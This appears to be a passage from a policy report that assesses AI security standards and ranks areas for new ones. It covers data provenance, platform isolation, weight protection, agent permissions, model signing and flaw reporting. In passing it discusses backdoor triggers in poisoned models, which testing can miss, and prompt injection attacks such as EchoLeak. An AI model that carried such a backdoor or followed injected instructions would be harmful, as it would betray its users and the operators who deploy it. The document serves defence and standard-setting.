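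Testing the finished model doesn't close the gap either, because a tester would have to hit on the trigger phrase by chance. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester trying 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Testers may find better methods, but no standard can yet specify a reliable one.

Records are still useful after someone discovers poisoned data, because a developer can work out which models used it. Thiergart and colleagues also require companies to note which version of the screening software checked each piece of data, so that they can rescan it when detection improves. A standard could require such records now. It should describe them as a way to trace and correct problems, because buyers may otherwise take a complete bill of materials as proof that the model is safe.

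### Sharing a computer with strangers

The retailer will probably run its model on rented accelerators in a data centre that also serves other companies. ETSI's technical specification TS 104 033, published in 2026, sets requirements for such platforms, including small ones outside the main data centres. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes the services a platform should provide.

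The protection most specific to AI is isolation between customers who share an accelerator. Without it, one customer's program might read data left in the chip's memory by another's job, such as parts of the retailer's model or a shopper's question. The platform also encrypts models and datasets with a separate key for each customer, and ties decryption to particular hardware so that a stolen copy can't be read elsewhere. To protect data during processing, ETSI relies on "confidential computing", in which the chip handles it inside a protected area that other software can't read.

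With secure boot, integrity checks begin when the machine is switched on. Each piece of software verifies the next before running it, so an operating system that an attacker has altered should not start. The specification also forbids remote login to the administrator account that has full control of the system, which an assessor can check in a minute.

Logs need protection because intruders often try to delete the evidence. The platform must store AI-related records so that nobody can quietly change or remove them. It must also be able to provide a "Model Bill of Materials", with proof that the record of a model's training is authentic. A record made by the platform during training is harder to falsify than one a publisher writes afterwards, but it can't show whether the data were clean.

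Training a large model can take weeks, and a crash or attack near the end could waste most of the money spent. The specification therefore requires the platform to support recovery, which normally means saving the model at intervals and restarting from the last good copy. That works well after a power failure or a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. After data poisoning, it works only if the company knows when the poisoned data arrived and has a copy from before then.

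Most of these requirements are ready for standardisation because an assessor can test them directly, for example by renting two accounts on the same machine and trying to read one account's data from the other, or by trying to alter the start-up software or delete a log. The requirement to detect attacks on a running model is less mature, for the same reason that commercial filters against prompt injection are.

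Buyers can easily overlook that isolation is meant mainly to keep customers apart, not to protect against someone who can open the machine. RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights but not yet ready for everyday use. The gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in current chips suggest that it is still unsuitable for defending against states. A retailer worried about other tenants can probably rely on confidential computing, but a laboratory worried about spies inside the data centre can't.

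### Should rules for a few laboratories be in a general standard?

The measures in RAND's first two security levels belong in a general standard, and ISO/IEC 27001 and ETSI's baseline already cover many of them. Almost any company with a valuable model should limit access to it, keep it off laptops and log who copies it. Several SL3 measures, such as requiring two people to approve any export of the weights, would also suit a medium-sized company that had fine-tuned a model on private data.

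Most of SL4 and SL5 does not belong in a general standard. A retailer has no reason to build a room that blocks radio signals, and if the standard required one, most companies would ignore it or declare large parts of it inapplicable. The starting requirements also differ greatly. NIST assumes in its outline for AI overlays that a system needs the catalogue's moderate baseline, while the SL5 draft is due to build on the American military's requirements for classified information.

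There is a reasonable case for keeping both in one family of documents. Cloud companies serve retailers and laboratories from similar equipment, and chip makers design security features years ahead, so common terms and tests would help them. Attackers at every level may also become more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national programme to reach the top level, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. Measures that only a laboratory needs today might then make sense for a bank.

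A separate profile for the most advanced developers would meet these needs better than a longer general standard. It could use the same catalogue and test methods but add stricter values, as the SL5 draft does with NIST's controls. Experts disagree about the upper levels, which is a reason to publish the profile first as a technical specification or as guidance, and to revise it often.

Even if such a profile were published, each company could still wait for its rivals to go first. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries make companies follow security rules, and identified four elements that matter: capable institutions, requirements, verification and enforcement. A standards body can write the requirements and help with verification, but governments would have to provide most of the rest. The SL5 draft has not settled verification either. It lets a company's own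 chief security officer approve its buildings, but leaves open whether that gives any real assurance.

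## Which areas are the best candidates for new standards

A standards committee could take up about ten subjects next, including weight protection. Several bodies already work on most of these subjects, and a new document can take experts three years to write, so a committee needs good reasons for its choice. Three earlier studies looked for gaps in AI security standards.

### What earlier studies found missing

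ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, commissioned the first of them, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023). It lists the finished, draft and planned documents of ISO/IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose standards could become harmonised standards. It also assesses how well these documents protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system throughout its life cycle, and compares the result with the draft AI Act.

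They concluded that general standards, mainly ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management, could already reduce part of the risk, because AI is essentially software. Companies mostly lacked guidance on how to apply these standards to AI. For example, a quality standard may contain good advice on preventing data manipulation but not mention data poisoning, a form of data manipulation.

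Other gaps needed more than guidance. Companies still had trouble tracing data and components throughout a system's life, and there were too few metrics and test procedures suited to machine learning. No standard adequately described the skills needed to assess AI systems. Some subjects, including defences against data poisoning, still needed research.

The ENISA study has two limits. Bezombes and colleagues could seldom read unfinished AI standards, so they had to judge them by their titles. They also published the study in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and their table of example attacks doesn't include prompt injection.

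A year later, the British research centre CETaS reached much the same view in *Towards Secure AI* (2024). It found that updating existing cybersecurity standards would solve many of the problems, but that supply chains and generative AI had created new problems. It asked governments to help people get access to the standards they need, and to fund research so that future standards offer specific remedies as well as lists of weaknesses. According to an AI Standards Hub webinar notice, *Towards secure AI for all* (2024), the centre treats standards as one of several tools for checking a system's security.

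In the most recent study, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts what the whole field should do first. They interviewed specialists, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects for importance. Seven others judged how hard each project would be. The team used these scores to calculate each project's cost-effectiveness, meaning its importance relative to the effort required and to how much others were already doing.

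"Establish AI security standards" ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Some narrower subjects ranked higher. Sharing incident information ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and permission rules for AI agents ranked third for importance. Specifications for the highest-quality attack testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

These rankings rest on the opinions of about 20 people, and they mainly concern the most advanced AI developers. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells attack tests and audits, and its researchers helped design the workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The high score for attack testing still deserves more caution than the one for incident sharing, because incident sharing is further from what Irregular sells.

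Standards bodies have since filled several of the gaps, at least in part.

| Gap | What has appeared since 2023 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on applying security standards to AI | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST's finished control overlays |
| Minimum requirements for all AI systems | ETSI EN 304 223 | An agreed way to assess conformity |
| Skills of assessors | ISO/IEC 42006, for auditors of management systems | An equivalent for people who test AI systems |
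| Tracing of data and components | Fields for models and datasets in bills of materials | Proof that the data are clean |
| Metrics and test procedures | China's content tests | Repeatable tests of resistance to attack |

### Five criteria

The earlier studies show where something is missing, but a committee also has to know whether it can write a useful document about it. Five criteria help to answer that:

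- **Threat.** Someone has shown, in an experiment or a real case, that the attack works.
- **Method.** Engineers know a safeguard that works and can describe it precisely enough for others to copy.
- **Demand.** A law, a customer or an insurer asks for it.
- **Gap.** No published standard already does the job adequately.
- **Test.** An outsider can check whether a company complies.

A clear "no" to any of these questions is a good reason not to start, because a standard wastes experts' time if another document has already solved the problem or if nobody can check the standard. The remaining areas rank by their number of "yes" answers. In a tie, the area with the more mature method comes first, because a committee can't standardize a method that nobody has worked out. The table is this report's own assessment.

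| Rank | Area | Threat | Method | Demand | Gap | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on agent actions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Reporting of AI vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Model signing and bills of materials | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 4 | Security testing methods | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 5 | Agent identity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
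| 6 | Data provenance | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 7 | Weight protection | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 8 | Baseline controls | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| 9 | Marking of generated content | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 10 | Shared terminology | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

The ranking does not account for how much harm an attack could do. Weight protection comes seventh because few thefts are publicly known and experts disagree about the upper security levels, even though a foreign state that stole a leading model could do far more damage than someone who tricked a shop's chatbot. The table is therefore a guide to what a committee could usefully write next, and a government deciding where to spend money might reasonably choose differently.

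Security testing is the hardest area to rank. Applying the AI Act requires common methods, and customers of testing firms need them too. Testing would rank third, ahead of model signing, if the maturity of its methods didn't count. But a model's score still changes with the strength of the attacker, so a pass mark would soon mean little. A committee could start with a smaller document on what every test report must state.

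### Limits on agents, and signed models

Limits on what an agent may do are the best candidate for a new standard because they still work when defences against prompt injection fail, as most published defences did against attacks adapted to them. They use ordinary engineering, and an assessor can test them without relying on the model's answers.

Demand is the weaker part of the case. Many companies and associations asked NIST for such rules, but no major law yet requires them for agents in general. Others may also fill the gap soon, since the ITU opened nine projects on agents in June 2026 and China is drafting a mandatory standard. Starting soon makes sense because the first good text could shape the others. A committee should not overstate the benefits, however, because permissions don't help when an attacker only wants to change the agent's answer.

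Model signing comes third, mostly because a standard for it would be easy to write. Signing tools and bill-of-materials formats already exist, so the standard could be short. It would mainly need to specify who must sign, who must check, and which fields a publisher must fill in.

When researchers publish a warning about a flaw in a software library, the retailer from the earlier examples can search its bill of materials for that library, but only if the warning and the bill of materials use the same name. According to notes by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told a forum in July 2026 that inconsistent names and missing identifiers make such matching difficult even for ordinary software. Downloaded models have the same problem, because other people compress them and publish the copies under new names.

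### What counts as a flaw in an AI system

Warnings of this kind depend on people reporting what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for such reports. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system break a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not the policy is written down. An incident is a real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A vulnerability, which safety engineers call a hazard, is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

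A researcher who finds a sentence that makes the retailer's chatbot reveal other customers' addresses has found a vulnerability. If a stalker uses that sentence to find someone, that is an incident. It is also an incident if the chatbot insults a customer unprovoked, even though there was no attacker.

Software companies already have a system for the first case. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the American non-profit MITRE runs with support from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives each publicly known flaw a number and a short description. Software makers, customers and security firms can then be sure they mean the same flaw. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, has a CVE number.

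People disagree about whether an AI model can have a CVE number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts, poisoned training data and leaks look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the programme's definition, and that the numbers should go to the software around the model. A working group of the CVE programme drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection and model files that run hidden code when someone opens them. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. A board member had warned the CVE Board (2024) that outside organisations might settle the question if the programme didn't.

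NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in the answer, but its argument is sound for general weaknesses. Every language model is open to prompt injection to some degree, so a CVE number that meant "this model can be tricked" would apply to all of them and help nobody. The argument is much weaker for a backdoor in one model file. The file is a specific product with a specific fault, and its publisher can withdraw it. The retailer would want to know whether it had downloaded that file, and a CVE number would help it find out.

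Studies of known flaws give some support to both sides. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub security warnings for packages that use language models. The most common weaknesses were old ones, such as code injection (24 cases) and unsafe loading of data (22). *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found the same for most software built around language models. But where the model itself takes part in the attack, about two-thirds of the flaws involved injecting or executing commands, and critical ratings were more common than in ordinary software.

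Severity scores fit these flaws poorly, as EchoLeak's two different scores suggest. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives another example, two similar threats that differ mainly in how many people have inside access. The second is more likely because an outside supplier's staff can also reach the system, but CVSS, the usual scoring method, hardly reflects the difference.

### Where people can report flaws now

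Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting schemes run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Seven of them show how much the schemes vary.

| Scheme | Systems it covers | What it accepts | Fields in the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 7 |
| Google's AI reward programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 |
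| AI Incident Database | Any | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 19 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | 53 |

A researcher who finds a trick that works on several companies' models has to fill in several of these forms. Longpre and colleagues met researchers who didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 schemes accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

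Most forms also omit details the developer needs, such as the model's version and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product. They ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box. Only two forms ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, which affects how urgently the company must act.

Few schemes have guidance for cases where the evidence itself is illegal. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as proof may be committing a crime.

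Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a flaw-reporting form, FLARE-AI. It starts with three yes-or-no questions, which determine the later ones: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can send one machine-readable report to many developers, security agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally, and the reporter decides who receives them.

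The people who built the new form also made the comparison, and the form naturally does best on their checklist. They have tried it with security researchers but haven't yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It doesn't produce reports in any regulator's format, so a company would still have to file separately with the authorities where the law requires it, as the EU AI Act does for serious incidents with high-risk systems and the most powerful models.

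### What a reporting standard could require

A standard could fix the definitions and a short list of compulsory fields, including the product, the model version, how the reporter accessed the model and the steps that cause the fault. The fields should also include how often the attack worked. An ordinary bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the steps, but a prompt injection may succeed once in 200 attempts, so a developer who tries it five times might wrongly conclude that the report is false.

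The standard would also need a rule for passing reports on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that forward each report according to its tags, so that Meta would automatically receive any report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. It also recommends a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits and prosecution, for researchers who follow agreed rules in good faith. A standards body can write those rules, but only companies and lawmakers can grant the protection.

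Compliance would be fairly easy to check. An assessor could send a company a test report, see how quickly someone answers, and run a program over the company's own reports to check for the required fields.

Information about incidents is harder to share than information about vulnerabilities, because a company that suffers an incident has reasons to stay quiet. Gekker and colleagues name legal liability, competition law and trade secrets among the obstacles. They suggest a dedicated organisation like those that banks, energy companies and hospitals already use to exchange warnings about attacks. Members could report near misses as well as actual harm, with identifying details removed. The organisation would have to work quickly, since a flaw in an AI model may no longer matter after a few months. It would also need strong security, because its records would attract attackers.

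The company also needs to know what to do after an incident. Gekker and colleagues propose separate written procedures for each role. The retailer might have to disconnect its chatbot from the order database, while the model company cancels stolen access keys, pauses fine-tuning or returns to an earlier version of the model. The researchers want organisations to test the procedures in exercises before adopting them widely.

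The greatest practical difficulty is that the people who handle vulnerability reports are already overworked. AI tools now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can check them. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE forum in July 2026, where participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and invented findings. They agreed that the programme needs better data but reached no clear consensus on wider changes. In August the CVE Board (2026) discussed a pilot scheme for frontier AI researchers within the group of organisations that assign CVE numbers, and planned a small group to look at duplicates and credit. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA published a framework in September for improving the quality of CVE records.

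A badly designed AI reporting standard would add to this load. Reporters want short forms, but recipients want enough detail to reproduce the fault. FLARE-AI's form, with a few required questions and some optional ones, is a sensible compromise, but a standard should probably also require some proof that the attack works before a report goes to dozens of organisations.

Longpre and colleagues note that ETSI and ISO are already developing standards for reporting flaws. This is a reason for other bodies to contribute to those drafts rather than start their own.

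### The three weakest candidates

Few people dispute that AI security needs shared terms. Bezombes and colleagues made a common terminology their first recommendation, warning that otherwise "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other". *LLM in the Middle* found that researchers use different names for the same way of tricking a model. Definitions of AI security also vary. Gekker and colleagues, for example, include the use of AI for defence.

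A new terminology standard would nevertheless be a poor use of a committee's time. ISO/IEC 22989 and NIST's list of attacks already provide definitions, and no one can test whether a company complies with a glossary. Gekker and colleagues also warn against fixing terms too early, since some disputes about words are disputes about ideas. Amending the existing documents, as ISO/IEC is doing for generative AI, is enough.

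Another baseline would be even harder to justify, because EN 304 223 already provides one. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* reports that 80 per cent of respondents to Britain's 2024 consultation endorsed the government's plan, and that each principle had the support of at least 83 per cent. People who answer such consultations are usually already interested in the subject, but the result helped to produce EN 304 223. Its weakness is that it has no binding way to assess conformity, and a second list of broad requirements would have the same fault. A committee that wants to help should work on conformity assessment instead.

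China's compulsory labels show strong legal demand for marking AI-generated content, but marking does not protect the AI system itself. Governments may have good reasons to want better marks, and specialists in images, sound and video should develop them. ITU, ISO and IEC already have a joint group on marking, which has mapped existing standards and remaining gaps, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

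### Too many bodies on the same subjects

In the same document, the ITU found that companies rarely adopt formal AI standards and can instead choose the most convenient of many industry frameworks, which are developed faster. Small firms, civil society groups and many poorer countries can't afford to take part in the standards committees, while large technology companies can send staff for up to 80 hours a week. Each extra committee on the same subject makes this imbalance worse.

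Some overlap is useful, because a second group may notice what the first one missed. Bezombes and colleagues accepted some competition between standards bodies. They worried more that cybersecurity and AI committees would set separate requirements for the same property, such as robustness. A company could then pass one test and fail the other.

The easiest remedy is a table that maps the provisions of one document to those of another. ETSI has made several, and Britain planned more, according to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. A supplier that follows NIST's profile can use one to see what else it would need to do for a customer who asks for the ETSI baseline.

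A mapping table goes out of date whenever either document changes, and auditors don't have to accept it. Mapping ten documents to each other takes 45 tables, one for each pair, while mapping them all to a common list takes only ten. A table can also hide differences in strength by matching a requirement in one document with a recommendation in the other.

Joint work avoids these problems by producing one text. CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC standards as European ones under long-standing agreements. The ITU, ISO and IEC held their first joint summit on AI standards in New Delhi in October 2024 and planned a second in Seoul. But summits don't draft standards, and bodies that write standards for different laws may need different texts, as the European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act showed. Joint committees can also be slower, since more members have to agree.

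SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, a commentary by the head of the security company Lasso, proposes a universal AI security standard with auditable controls, independent certification and room for local differences. He argues that without one, a company that suffers a breach can't show that it had followed accepted good practice, and teams within a single firm may follow different rules. These are real problems, especially for a company that works in several countries.

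One document is unlikely to solve them. His examples of competing standards include the AI Act and company guidelines, and a new standard would not replace a law. Governments also disagree about what a standard should protect, as China's list of forbidden content shows. A text they could all accept would probably be as broad as the ETSI baseline, which IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* already calls the first globally applicable standard of its kind. Lasso would also benefit if a certificate increased demand for security products, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

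A smaller remedy would be a shared set of codes for attacks on AI, like the CVE programme's numbers for software flaws. Hundreds of organisations find and describe those flaws in their own ways, but anyone can match their records because they use the same numbers. If ETSI, ISO/IEC, the ITU and NIST all attached codes from one list of attacks to their requirements, a company could see which provisions deal with the same threat. NIST's list already has such codes, but other governments may hesitate to rely on an American agency for them, so the bodies would first have to agree on who maintains the list.
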